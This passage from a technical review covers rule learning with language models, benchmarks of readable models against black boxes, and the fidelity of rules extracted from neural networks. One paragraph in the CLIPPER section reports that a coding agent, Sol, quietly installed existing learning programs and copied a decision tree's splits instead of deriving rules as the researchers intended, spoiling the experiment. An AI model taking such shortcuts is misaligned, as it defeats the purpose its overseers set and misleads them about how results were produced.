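Asking the language model for the whole ruleset at once, rather than in rounds as CLIPPER does, raised the average error from 23.2% to 23.9% with 250 examples and from 22.4% to 24.8% with 1,200. The comparison somewhat favours CLIPPER, because the single prompt contained only 100 examples, while CLIPPER draws a new sample every round.

Asking for one rule at a time seems to matter more than boosting. Kumar and colleagues also tried sequential covering, which removes the examples that each new rule covers and gives the rules no points. The language model did about equally well this way, with errors of 23.0% and 22.5%, so the points added little to its accuracy on these tables. They were more useful to SLIPPER's own search, whose error with 250 examples rose from 23.9% to 24.6% when covering replaced boosting.

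The choice of language model made little difference inside CLIPPER. Six models, from the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B to Anthropic's Sonnet 5, had average errors between 23.3% and 24.8%. Small models did much worse as general coding agents, which can explore the data and write programs freely. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 had an error of 28.1% as an agent and 24.2% inside CLIPPER.

Stronger agents found their own shortcut. Kumar and colleagues wanted the agents to work out rules from the examples, but in 10 of 24 runs OpenAI's model Sol installed existing learning programs. In one run, it fitted a decision tree and copied the tree's splits into if-then statements. When the researchers forbade the shortcut and repeated the runs, Sol's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. They note that "readable rules alone do not reveal how they were found". The shortcut spoiled the experiment, but someone who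 only wants an accurate ruleset might welcome it, because Sol with the older programs beat CLIPPER by 2.8 points.

### RuleChef

In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) also have a language model write rules as code, mostly regular expressions for text. RuleChef starts with a complete ruleset and then repairs it. It groups the ruleset's errors by type, shows the model a sample from each group, and prompts it for new or improved rules. It accepts only changes that do well on examples the model wasn't shown. If two rules disagree, RuleChef follows the one with the higher priority instead of adding up points, and it breaks ties by precision on those same examples.

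The unseen examples turned out to be important. In a test on court decisions, the rules had to find personal information that should be removed. Kovács and colleagues counted separately how well the rules found items with a fixed format, such as dates and case numbers, and items that depend on meaning, such as names and places:

| Version | F1, fixed format | F1, meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole ruleset in one attempt | 74.2 | 7.4 |
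| With repairs | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| With repairs checked on unseen examples | 83.5 | 44.4 |

Each figure comes from a single run. Repeated runs vary by about three points, but most of these differences are much larger.

People can also ask the model to repair rules. One of RuleChef's rules for quantities wrongly matched case numbers such as "1432/03". After the researchers explained this in one sentence, the model rewrote the rule, and the F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6. Repairing this rule and two others took 92 seconds. However, F1 fell by 2.7 points for a type of information that nobody had commented on.

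Kumar and colleagues compared RuleChef with CLIPPER on sorting questions to a bank into five topics, using the same language model for both. With 200 training examples, CLIPPER's error was 8.0% and RuleChef's was 39.7%. RuleChef's error was higher mainly because its rules matched only about half of the questions, and Kumar and colleagues assigned the rest to the most common topic. Kovács and colleagues designed RuleChef to favour precision and to leave unmatched cases to another model if necessary. In their own test, with a different language model, the rules matched 62.5% of the questions and were nearly always right about those. CLIPPER is therefore much better as a complete classifier, but the comparison is weak evidence of how well RuleChef would work as the first stage of a larger system.

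### Decision trees over coded features

A language model can also write the features that conditions test, leaving an ordinary learning algorithm to build the predictor from them. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) uses chess to explain why this helps. A decision tree that tests one square of the board at a time learns almost nothing about who is winning. But a few lines of code can calculate the difference in value between the two sides' pieces, and a single test of that number already gives a useful prediction.

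The first algorithm, F2, prompts the language model for features, trains a random forest on them, and measures how much the forest relies on each. It then gives the model some of the features with their scores and prompts it for better ones. The other algorithm, D-ID3, grows a single tree. It picks the leaf with the most errors, gives the model the questions that lead there, and prompts it for a feature that would separate the cases in that leaf. If the data can be written as text, the prompt also includes examples from it.

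Poesia and Sampaio call the resulting models interpretable, but one of their chess models can use up to 50,000 lines of code. A person could read any one feature, but hardly the whole model. Large tree ensembles have the same problem, and a language model can easily write far more code than anyone will read.

### Rules that a language model judges

Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* that language models should write code whenever the data allow it. They predict which startup founders will succeed, using 4,500 profiles with fields for education, jobs and earlier companies. A language model judging 30 rules for each founder would have to make 135,000 judgments and might answer the same question differently the next time. Code gives the same answer every time, and a programmer can inspect and correct it.

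This argument works because the profiles are already in structured fields. It is much harder to write code that decides whether a tweet sounds authentic. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps rules of this kind as sentences. A language model proposes five rules from 20 labelled examples. For every rule and training example, it then judges whether the rule counts for the positive class (+1), counts against it (−1), or doesn't apply (0). RLIE discards rules that apply to fewer than 20% of the training examples.

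A logistic regression then gives each rule its points, with a penalty that can set useless rules to zero. The score has the usual form, except that a rule can count in either direction:

score(x) = b + Σ w_r · z_r(x), where z_r(x) is −1, 0 or +1

Next, RLIE gives the language model the 20 examples with the largest errors and prompts it for new or revised rules. It keeps at most ten rules, recalculates the points, and repeats these steps until accuracy on validation data stops improving.

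One task is to predict which of two tweets on the same subject gets more retweets. In one run, a rule favouring tweets with an authentic personal voice had 0.223 points, and one favouring clear and easily understood tweets had 0.178. If the two rules favour different tweets, the tweet with the personal voice leads by 0.045 points before the constant is added, which makes the prediction barely better than a coin toss.

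Yang and colleagues also tested whether the language model could combine the rules itself. They compared the regression with three prompts that contained the rules, the rules with their points, or both of these with the regression's answer. The table shows the accuracy in percent with the model DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Who makes the final prediction | Fake reviews | Stress in posts | Headlines | Citations | AI-written text | Retweets |
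|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 70.9 | 82.3 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 90.7 | 65.7 |
| Model with rules | 65.7 | 77.5 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 89.6 | 64.4 |
| Model with rules and points | 65.4 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 55.2 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| Model with rules, points and the regression's answer | 69.5 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 89.3 | 64.7 |

Telling the model the points lowered its accuracy on five of the six tasks. Even when it was given the regression's answer, it did worse on five tasks than if it had repeated that answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that language models are good at proposing and judging rules but bad at weighing them. However, the regression also had the advantage of using judgments the model had made one rule at a time, while the prompts asked the model to consider all the rules together. The researchers could isolate the effect of weighing by giving the model its own separate judgments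 and asking it only to combine them.

Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Interpretable Learners*, arrange judged rules in a tree instead of a sum. At each node, a language model follows written instructions to sort a case into a branch. Another model writes those instructions by summarizing how the labelled examples that reach the node differ. The method then expands the node with the most errors. Wang and colleagues tested it on pictures of creatures from a video game released after the models' training data ended, and the trees identified about 96% of the creatures correctly. People who followed the same written rules got 90% right, compared with 73% for people who used an older method's trees, which are based on example images.

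### When a black box judges the conditions

A ruleset is supposed to let a reader follow the whole calculation. If a language model judges the conditions, the reader can follow only the final sum. The ruleset shows that "authentic personal voice" added 0.223 points, but not why the model found one tweet more authentic than another. The most difficult part of the prediction is therefore a black box, and the author's dialect or a misspelling could affect the model's judgment without appearing in the rules.

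RLIE's prompt makes this problem worse because it has the model judge which tweet will get more retweets according to the rule, not just whether a tweet has a personal voice. The model could ignore the rule and answer with its own guess. The rule would then seem predictive because of the model's general knowledge of Twitter. Yang and colleagues could test for this by replacing a rule with an irrelevant sentence and checking whether the judgments still predict retweets. HypotheSAEs avoids the problem by having the model judge only whether a description fits the text, with no mention of the outcome.

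Yang and colleagues defend using a language model to judge meaning, which formulas can't capture, and a regression to do the weighing, which language models do badly. If a prediction is wrong, an analyst can at least see which rule was responsible. Wang and colleagues reply more directly that human perception isn't interpretable either. Nobody can explain how the brain turns light into the image of a bird, yet people can use rules about beaks and feathers to teach each other to identify birds. Wang and colleagues consider a model interpretable if people without special knowledge can understand and apply its rules.

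This answer is convincing when people agree on whether a condition holds. If a rule depends on whether a creature has wings, anyone can check the model's judgment by looking at the picture, and it hardly matters how the model reached it. But two careful readers may disagree about whether a tweet is authentic, and then neither can show that the model is wrong. Before relying on such a rule, an analyst could have several people judge a sample of cases and measure how often they agree with each other and with the model.

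## How much accuracy explicit rules give up

Rudin expects interpretable models to match black boxes on noisy tabular data, while Breiman expected simpler models to be less accurate. Benchmarks can test both expectations, but the result depends on the data, how many rules the ruleset may contain, and which black box it is compared with.

### Additive models on tables

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most favourable results for readable models. The researchers compared seven generalized additive models (GAMs) with seven common machine learning models on 20 tables. A GAM has a curve for each column and makes a prediction by adding up the heights of the curves. To predict missed appointments, one curve might show how the risk rises with the number of days since booking, and another how it varies with age. After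 68,500 runs, including an extensive search for good settings, the researchers concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tables.

This conclusion contradicts the idea that every gain in readability reduces accuracy, but it is compatible with a small average loss or a large loss on a few tables. The conclusion is also about curves, not short rulesets. A curve made of steps is equivalent to a set of one-condition rules ("booked more than 10 days ahead: +0.2", "more than 11 days ahead: +0.1"), so some GAMs are formally weighted rulesets. But a single curve can have dozens of steps, and people read it as a chart instead of adding up points.

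Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, point out that Kruschel and colleagues left out other kinds of readable models. Billa's team tested 16 methods on 216 tables, without any black boxes for comparison. For predicting a number, the best results usually came from programs that search for a formula and from explainable boosting machines (EBMs), a type of GAM that can also include pairs of columns. On the 79 tables with a yes-or-no outcome, the ranking changed from table to table, so analysts who want an accurate readable classifier have to try several.

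### Weighted rulesets on tables

FLARE provides a more direct test, because it is a weighted ruleset. For *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*, its developers ran it on 42 tables from a standard collection, OpenML-CC18, with between 500 and 67,557 rows. They gave each method the same tuning budget, up to 30 settings or one hour for each split of the data. They also ran FLARE without tuning on the 38 classification tasks of TabArena, a benchmark that ranks methods for tables and keeps adding new ones. The AUROC figures cover the 30 TabArena tasks with a yes-or-no outcome:

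| Model | Average number of rules (CC18 / TabArena) | Macro-F1 on CC18 | AUROC on TabArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | – | 78.8 | 0.850 |
| EBM | – | 77.9 | 0.844 |
| Random forest | – | 77.8 | 0.828 |
| FLARE, tuned | not reported | 77.7 | – |
| FLARE, default | 269 / 311 | 77.2 | 0.825 |
| RuleFit | 378 / 69 | 74.4 | 0.817 |
| Small FLARE, default | 33 / 32 | 74.0 | 0.794 |
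| Logistic regression | – | 73.7 | 0.817 |

On CC18, tuned FLARE scored 1.00 to 1.11 macro-F1 points below three gradient-boosted tree programs. It did about as well as random forests and EBMs and beat seven other rule learners, including RIPPER and CORELS, by 7.69 to 12.38 points.

The TabArena results are less favourable. CatBoost had a lower error than FLARE on all 38 tasks, and the EBM had a lower error on 37. FLARE beat logistic regression on 21 tasks and lost on 17, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the gap between CatBoost and FLARE is modest, at 0.025 AUROC.

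### How many rules the accuracy takes

The one-point gap on CC18 belongs to a large model. Default FLARE, an average of eight models, keeps about 269 rules after the removal of duplicates and unused ones. Its developers also tried smaller versions. The last column compares these untuned versions with tuned CatBoost:

| Rules kept | Models averaged | Macro-F1 | Points behind CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
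| 18 | 1 | 72.0 | 6.7 |
| 33 | 1 | 74.0 | 4.8 |
| 67 | 1 | 74.9 | 3.8 |
| 163 | 1 | 75.1 | 3.7 |
| 107 | 8 | 76.3 | 2.5 |
| 172 | 8 | 76.9 | 1.9 |
| 269 | 8 | 77.2 | 1.5 |

A single model hardly improves beyond 67 rules. Eight averaged models with 172 rules do clearly better than one model with 163. Much of FLARE's accuracy therefore comes from averaging, not just from having more rules. Each of the eight models learns from a different part of the training data, so the accidental patterns they pick up partly cancel out. Random forests beat single trees for the same reason. The average is harder to read than a single model because it contains eight overlapping descriptions of the same data.

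Readers might save time by looking only at the rules that matter most for a given case. FLARE's developers tested predictions based on the ten largest contributions alone, which lowered macro-F1 by 0.32 points on tables with two classes and by 2.44 on tables with more. Using only five rules lowered it by 3.17 points. Ten rules are therefore usually enough for a prediction of similar quality on a yes-or-no question, but finding those ten requires evaluating the whole ruleset.

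A person could read the 33-rule version in a few minutes, but it is not clearly better than logistic regression. Its average macro-F1 is slightly higher, but its average rank among the 20 methods is worse (10.5 against 8.9). Tuning might help, since logistic regression was tuned and the 33-rule version was not. A different way of estimating the gradient also raised its macro-F1 to 75.1, which would still be almost four points behind CatBoost.

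### Weak competitors

FLARE's lead of 7.69 to 12.38 points over other rule learners leaves out RuleFit, which the paper groups with tree methods and which is only 3.3 points behind. The comparison also leaves out SLIPPER.

The scoring also suited FLARE, because macro-F1 weights rare and common classes equally, as FLARE's training does by default. FLARE's developers included this weighting among the settings they tried for the gradient-boosted trees, the random forest and logistic regression, but not for RIPPER, CORELS and the other rule learners. AUROC depends much less on the weighting, and by that measure FLARE is only 0.008 ahead of RuleFit, which used 69 rules on those tasks compared with FLARE's 311.

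RIPPER, CORELS and RuleFit were also at a disadvantage on the 14 CC18 tables with more than two classes. They could handle only yes-or-no questions, so FLARE's developers trained one model per class. If a case matched no model or several, they assigned it to the most common of the possible classes. This crude method may partly explain why CORELS finished almost 12 points behind FLARE. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, CORELS's error rate was only about one percentage point higher than SLIPPER's.

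Random rules with points set by regression outscored four published rule and tree learners that use gradient descent. FLARE's developers grew 30 random trees with up to 960 leaves in total, treated each leaf as a rule, and used a regression to set the points. This model scored 72.2, while the four published learners scored between 57.9 and 67.0 with their default settings. Resetting the points of the best of the four, RRL, with the regression raised its score from 67.0 to 71.3 without changing its rules. FLARE emphasizes points because of these results, but the regression also gave rare classes extra weight, which could account for part of the gain.

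### Tables too noisy to separate methods

Of the 42 CC18 tables, 17 have fewer than 1,000 rows. An accuracy of about 60% measured on 500 rows has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a one-point difference on such a table means little. An average over many tables is more reliable, but it can mix tables where all methods perform about equally with tables where the black box is far more accurate. If rules lost nothing on 30 tables and four points on each of the other 12, the average loss would be 1.1 points.

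The gap here is spread across many tables. FLARE was more than half a point worse than CatBoost on 25, within half a point on 11, and more than half a point better on six. The close results fit Rudin's argument that noisy data allow many good models. They could also mean that both methods missed the same pattern, or that some tables were too small to show a difference.

### Pretrained models

Pretrained tabular models have replaced gradient-boosted trees as the most accurate black boxes for tables. Most are transformers trained on large numbers of artificial tables. They make predictions for a new table without further training, by taking in its labelled and unlabelled rows together.

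Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the TabArena leaderboard as it stood at the end of October, with 99 entries on 51 tables. TabArena uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 means about ten wins for every loss. A win here is a lower error on the same table. The last column shows how much lower the error of the best method on each table was, on average:

| Method | Elo rating | Error of the best method |
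|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 4% lower |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,859 | 8% lower |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and averaged | 1,410 | 17% lower |
| CatBoost, tuned and averaged | 1,400 | 17% lower |
| EBM, tuned and averaged | 1,254 | 21% lower |
| Random forest, default | 1,000 | 28% lower |
| Linear model, tuned and averaged | 988 | 34% lower |

For yes-or-no questions, the error is 1 minus the AUROC. If CatBoost had an AUROC of 0.85 on some table, a 17% lower error would mean an AUROC of about 0.875. That difference is as large as the average difference between CatBoost and FLARE.

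FLARE is not on this leaderboard, but it did about as well as a default random forest on the 38 classification tasks, so its rating would probably be near 1,000. The estimate is rough because the other 13 tables have numerical outcomes, on which pretrained models are especially strong. It still suggests that the rating gap between rules and the best models on TabArena has roughly doubled since pretrained models overtook boosted trees, although the rules haven't got worse.

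Other rankings from the same months also place pretrained models well ahead. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) compares 37 methods and places TabFM, another pretrained model, about 400 points above tuned LightGBM. The order at the top changes quickly. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranked a "Thinking" version of TabPFN-3.5 first, but that version is missing from the October table.

Kumo-Tabular's lead over CatBoost is smaller on BeyondArena, a second benchmark that Cheng and colleagues used. It leads by 236 points on BeyondArena's 98 classification tables, or about four wins for every loss, compared with 557 points on TabArena, or about 25 wins for every loss. Some of BeyondArena's tables test whether a model still works in a later period or on new groups, which is closer to how a clinic would use it. These harder tests may not be the only reason for the smaller lead, because the two benchmarks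 differ in other ways too.

### Images described by concepts

Rules work badly on raw pixels, because the brightness of one pixel gives almost no information about what a picture shows. For images, FLARE was therefore used as the second stage of a concept bottleneck model. In the first stage, a neural network estimates whether an image has certain human-defined properties, such as a striped wing. The second stage predicts the class from these properties, usually with logistic regression, which FLARE replaced.

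They tested it on photos of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, on 717 types of scene with 102 concepts, and on skin lesions in five diagnosis groups with 12 concepts. The second stage learned either from the network's estimates or from labels that people had assigned, but the test always used the network's estimates. The figures are macro-F1 scores:

| Dataset | FLARE, trained on estimates | Logistic regression, trained on estimates | FLARE, trained on human labels | Logistic regression, trained on human labels |
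|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 43.9 | 43.6 | 44.3 | 45.5 |
| Scenes | 12.4 | 10.9 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Skin lesions | 45.4 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 39.5 |

FLARE beat the other rule-based methods in five of these six settings. It did about as well as logistic regression on birds and scenes. On skin lesions, it was far ahead of logistic regression in one setting and clearly behind in the other, but both results are weak evidence because the skin lesion data has only 413 training images and 395 test images.

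The experiment shows that rules are a good substitute for a weighted sum once a network has supplied the concepts. It doesn't measure how much accuracy an image classifier loses by predicting from concepts, because it includes no network that predicts the class directly from the image. That loss could be large, because 102 properties may not contain enough information to tell 717 types of scene apart.

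The rules for birds and scenes also weren't very informative. A version of FLARE with up to 960 rules did no better with learned conditions than with random ones (39.1 against 39.5 on birds, and 10.8 against 11.9 on scenes). On four artificial tasks with known rules, learned and random conditions both led to a perfect score, but the learned ruleset contained 90% of the correct rules and the random one only 42%. A ruleset can therefore be fully accurate while missing most of the rules that generated the data.

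### Graphs

In a graph, cases are linked to each other. In Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, the cases are scientific papers linked by citations, and the task is to predict each paper's topic from its words and those of its neighbours, the papers it is linked to. Graph neural networks do this by repeatedly combining a paper's embedding with those of its neighbours. FLARE's rules can test whether a paper contains a word, and whether some, many or most of its neighbours do. In a fourth dataset, EMOGI, the cases are genes linked by interactions between their proteins, and the task is to identify genes that drive cancer.

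| Dataset | Labelled papers for training | Different words | FLARE | Graph convolutional network | Graph attention network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 60 | 500 | 78.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Cora | 140 | 1,433 | 76.6% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| Citeseer | 120 | 3,703 | 57.0% | 70.9% | 71.4% |

On PubMed, the difference is smaller than FLARE's variation between training runs. On EMOGI, which has only 64 variables per gene, FLARE scored 76.2 and the graph convolutional network 74.4, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This measure is higher when a model ranks the few cancer genes near the top.

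Explicit rules probably lose so much accuracy on Citeseer because the dataset has many words and few labelled papers. Its vocabulary has about 31 words for each labelled paper, and most papers contain only a small fraction of them. A condition on one word therefore applies to very few training papers, and a rule that combines several words may apply to none. An earlier version of FLARE reached 41.8% accuracy on Citeseer with random conditions and 51.7% with learned ones. But even learned rules depend on individual words, while a network can combine weak evidence from hundreds of them.

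The ratio of words to papers doesn't fully explain the loss in accuracy. The ratio is about 10 on Cora and 8 on PubMed, yet FLARE loses five to seven percentage points on Cora and almost nothing on PubMed. Cora has seven topics and PubMed has three, which may make the words on PubMed easier to turn into rules. The problem isn't specific to FLARE, since RuleFit had a similar pattern, scoring slightly below FLARE on Cora and PubMed and two points above it on Citeseer.

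### Missing links in knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between two entities, such as "Anna – daughter of – Maria". Many true facts are missing, and a model's task is to fill them in. Given "Anna – granddaughter of – ?", the model ranks all entities as possible answers. Embedding models represent each entity as a list of numbers and each relation as an operation on such lists. They apply the "granddaughter of" operation to Anna's list and check which entity's list best matches the result.

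Dash and Gonçalves (2023), in *Rule Induction in Knowledge Graphs Using Linear Programming*, use weighted rules instead. A rule describes a path: if X is a daughter of Y, and Y is a daughter of Z, then X is a granddaughter of Z. A possible answer's score is the sum of the weights of all the rules that lead to it. To choose the weights for each relation, Dash and Gonçalves minimize:

Σ η_i + τ · Σ neg_k · w_k, subject to Σ (1 + length of rule k) · w_k ≤ κ

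Here w_k is the weight of rule k, between 0 and 1, and η_i is the amount by which the score of known fact i falls short of 1. The term neg_k is the number of times rule k leads to an answer that isn't a known fact, and τ sets the penalty for this. The limit κ keeps the ruleset small, and long rules count more toward that limit.

They compared their method with three embedding models from 2018 and 2019, using the best published settings where available. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so it is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

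| Knowledge graph | Rules per relation | MRR, rules | MRR, best embedding model | Correct answer in top 10, rules | Correct answer in top 10, best embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR (word meanings) | 15.6 | 0.459 | 0.469 | 53.2% | 54.5% |
| UMLS (medical concepts) | 4.2 | 0.869 | 0.962 | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Kinship (family relations) | 21.0 | 0.746 | 0.891 | 95.9% | 98.7% |
| YAGO3-10 (general facts) | 7.8 | 0.449 | 0.574 | 68.4% | 70.5% |
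| FB15k-237 (general facts) | 14.2 | 0.255 | 0.362 | 40.2% | 55.5% |

On four of the five graphs, the rules ranked the correct answer in the top ten nearly as often as the best embedding model did. On one of those four, WN18RR, they also ranked it first almost as often (for 42.2% of questions, compared with 43.6%). On the other three, they ranked it first much less often; on YAGO3-10, for example, they did so for 36.7% of questions, compared with 49.9%. One likely reason is that a rule gives the same score to every entity it leads to, while an embedding model gives almost every entity a different score. If Maria has two parents in the graph, the granddaughter rule scores both equally, even though the question is about only one of them. Dash and Gonçalves break such ties at random.

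More rules sometimes help. On UMLS, the rule learner AnyBURL reached an MRR of 0.940 with about 1,800 rules per relation, which nearly closes the gap. On Kinship, it used more than 6,600 rules per relation and still did worse than Dash and Gonçalves did with 21. Dash and Gonçalves's rulesets are also larger than they appear in the table. On FB15k-237, 14.2 rules for each of the 237 relations comes to about 3,400 in total, although any one question involves only one relation.

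Rules have an advantage when the graph contains entities that were missing from the training data, because a path rule can apply to any entity and these embedding models can't make predictions about new ones. Dash and Gonçalves compared rules with GraIL, a neural network that also works with new entities. The rules had a higher MRR on all six datasets for which both methods produced results, for instance 0.682 against 0.556 on one version of WN18RR. These comparisons are several years old, and stronger models of either kind could change the gaps.

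### Free text and raw images

The accuracy lost by using rules is least certain for free text. CLIPPER clearly beat older readable learners on spam and reviews, but Kumar and colleagues did not compare it with a network trained on the same texts. Movva and colleagues compared their named rules only with a linear model on an embedding, a weak black box.

A fair test would train a classifier on the full texts and compare it with a ruleset of fixed size that doesn't need a language model to make predictions. The result would probably vary with the task. A few words can identify spam or a paper on machine learning, but sarcasm in a review depends on the whole sentence. For raw images, the same test would need rules that refer directly to pixels, and these would almost certainly do badly. Every successful image method described so far uses a network or a language model to recognize what is in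 the picture before applying any rules.

### Where the cost is small and where it is large

How much accuracy rules give up depends partly on the size of the table. Across both benchmarks, FLARE's average rank among 20 methods was 4.8 on tables with up to 1,000 rows and between 6.1 and 6.8 on larger ones. Logistic regression also did better on the small tables, with an average rank of 5.7, compared with worse than 8.8 on the larger ones. With few rows, a complex model has too little data to learn patterns that a simple one would miss. A clinic with 800 past bookings could therefore expect to lose little accuracy by using rules, while a bank with 100,000 customers should expect to lose more.

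The loss of accuracy also depends on how the columns interact. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy on data dominated by interactions among many columns. Rules with several conditions can avoid this problem if the interactions are few and clear-cut. For example, one CC18 table lists final tic-tac-toe positions, and the task is to tell whether the first player has won. Curves for single squares can't express this, but eight three-condition rules, one for each winning line, classify every position correctly. If the outcome depended on thousands of such combinations, a readable ruleset would have to leave most of them out.

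Benchmark averages can't show for certain how large the accuracy gap will be on a new table, but an analyst can measure it quickly before deciding whether readable rules are worth any loss in accuracy. A pretrained model needs no training on the table, and FLARE took about 35 seconds to train on a typical CC18 table.

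## Whether extracted rules describe what a network computes

An organization that finds readable rules too inaccurate can keep its neural network and extract rules to explain it. This helps only if the rules describe what the network computes. Some extraction methods learn the rules from the network's outputs, while others derive them from its weights.

### Fidelity needs a baseline

TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik presented in 1995, runs the network on the training cases and grows a decision tree that predicts the network's outputs instead of the real outcomes. Each split leaves fewer cases for the next one, so TREPAN also makes up new cases and runs the network on them. If a clinic has only six patients over 80, for example, TREPAN can create hundreds of artificial ones.

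Artificial cases can also separate columns that are correlated in real data. Suppose all of the clinic's patients over 70 book by phone and nobody else does. A rule about age and a rule about phone bookings would have the same fidelity, even if the network uses only age. Running the network on an imaginary 75-year-old who booked online would show which rule is wrong.

Researchers usually measure fidelity on ordinary test cases, where such differences rarely show up. In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) trained a small network on each of four tabular datasets and compared each network with two decision trees. One tree learned from the network's outputs, as in TREPAN but without artificial cases. The other learned from the real outcomes, without using the network.

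| Dataset | Fidelity, tree trained on real outcomes | Fidelity, tree trained on network's outputs | Second tree's fidelity where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 94.1% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraception | 82.0% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admission | 98.4% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Cars | 93.1% | 95.1% | 38.5% |

On the census data, the tree trained without the network matched it on 94.1% of test cases, and training a tree on the network's outputs raised agreement by only 0.8 points. Models trained on the same data mostly agree because they learn the same patterns. On the nursery data, the network was 98.8% accurate and the tree trained without it was 97.5% accurate, so they could disagree on at most 3.7% of cases. A fidelity of 95% is therefore weak evidence that extracted rules describe what the network computes, unless a model trained without the network matches it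 much less often, as on the contraception data.

The last column matters most to someone trying to find out why a network made a mistake. On the cars data, the tree matched fewer than half of the network's errors, although this figure probably comes from only 13 cases.

### Rules that outperform their network

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) extracts weighted rulesets from a neural network by simulated evolution. The method keeps a population of 100 rulesets, combines and mutates them over 200 generations, and favours those that most often give the same output as the network. Each rule that applies adds its points to one class, and the ruleset predicts the class with the most points.

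Kodavanti and colleagues tested this on data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. They trained the network, which had hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons, only on patients whose measurements all lay in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the range of the data. They then tested the network and the rules on the remaining patients, who had extreme values. The rules were more accurate than the network in seven of nine tests. In one heart disease test, the rules diagnosed 85.7% of patients correctly and the network 71.9%.

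A ruleset that outperforms its network on a group of patients can't accurately describe what the network computes for that group. In the heart disease test, their accuracies differed by 13.8 percentage points, so the two must have disagreed on at least 13.8% of patients.

Kodavanti and colleagues report accuracy but not fidelity, though for one breast cancer test fidelity can be partly worked out from accuracy. The network made no errors on new patients from the middle of the range, so the rules' fidelity there equalled their accuracy, 94.7%. On patients with extreme values, the rules were 92.5% accurate and the network 75.9%, so fidelity was at most 83.4%. These rulesets averaged only 1.5 conditions.

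The short rulesets seem to describe the diseases better than they describe the network. The rules that imitated the network might capture its general approach and leave out its mistakes. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest something similar, arguing that the network smooths out noise in the diagnoses and so makes the underlying pattern easier to learn. But the same pattern could be learned without the network. When they also rewarded short rulesets, rules evolved directly from the real diagnoses beat the network in seven of nine tests too. In five of the nine, those rules were also more accurate on unfamiliar patients than the rules that imitated the network.

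In another experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues generated random patients, as TREPAN does when it runs short of cases, and evolved rules to match the network on them. On real patients from the middle of the range, these rules were less accurate than the earlier ones in all nine tests. The researchers believe that the network is unreliable where it had little training data, and that the rules reproduced its mistakes there. Reproducing those mistakes is a disadvantage if the rules are meant to replace the network, but someone who wants to know how the network works needs to see them. The rules in *NeuroRule* look useful as predictors, and a hospital could follow Rudin's advice and use them instead of the network.

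### Simplifications that fail on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar problem when they simplified a network's internals. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets of 20 types. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

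The transformer does this through attention, which lets it take information from selected earlier positions. It calculates a list of numbers called a query for the current position and another called a key for each position it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position gets.

Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys in one layer and left the rest of the model unchanged. In one version, they kept only the four directions in which the queries and keys varied most. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was almost always right, but the simplified model often predicted something else. Anyone who relied on the simplified model would have concluded that the original couldn't handle new patterns.

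A different simplification, which gave all the attention to the single best key, matched the original network on new patterns. It did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in the training data, where the original was right about 75% of the time. So a simplification can also make a network look more capable than it is.

Experiments with larger models trained to complete Java code had similar results. The simplified models matched the originals less closely on code in another programming language. The gap seemed larger for predictions that require exact steps, such as matching brackets, than for those that can draw on many nearby clues.

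None of these simplified models was a ruleset, although one of the methods, which sorts queries and keys into clusters, resembles a traditional way of extracting rules from networks. A surrogate ruleset usually replaces the whole network rather than part of one layer, so it can go wrong in more ways.

### Exact rules for a tiny network

Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules avoids these problems by deriving rules from the network's weights. It relies on a common type of neuron that adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. For any group of inputs that switch on the same neurons, the network therefore reduces to a single weighted sum.

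Lal and Mithal give the example of a network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe. Each word in the formulas stands for 1 if it describes the tomato and 0 if it doesn't:

neuron 1 = max(0, 4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

neuron 2 = max(0, 3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The tomato counts as ripe if neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1 is at least zero.

| Tomato | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Result | Prediction |
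|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, medium or big | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ripe |
| Red, small | 0 | 0 | −1 | Not ripe |
| Yellow, any size | 0 | 0 | −1 | Not ripe |

Two rules give the same predictions as this network: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium, or if it is red and big. For larger networks, NN2Rules goes layer by layer, finding which combinations of values switch each neuron on and combining these conditions with those from the previous layer. The final rules match the network on every possible input, so their fidelity is 100% by design.

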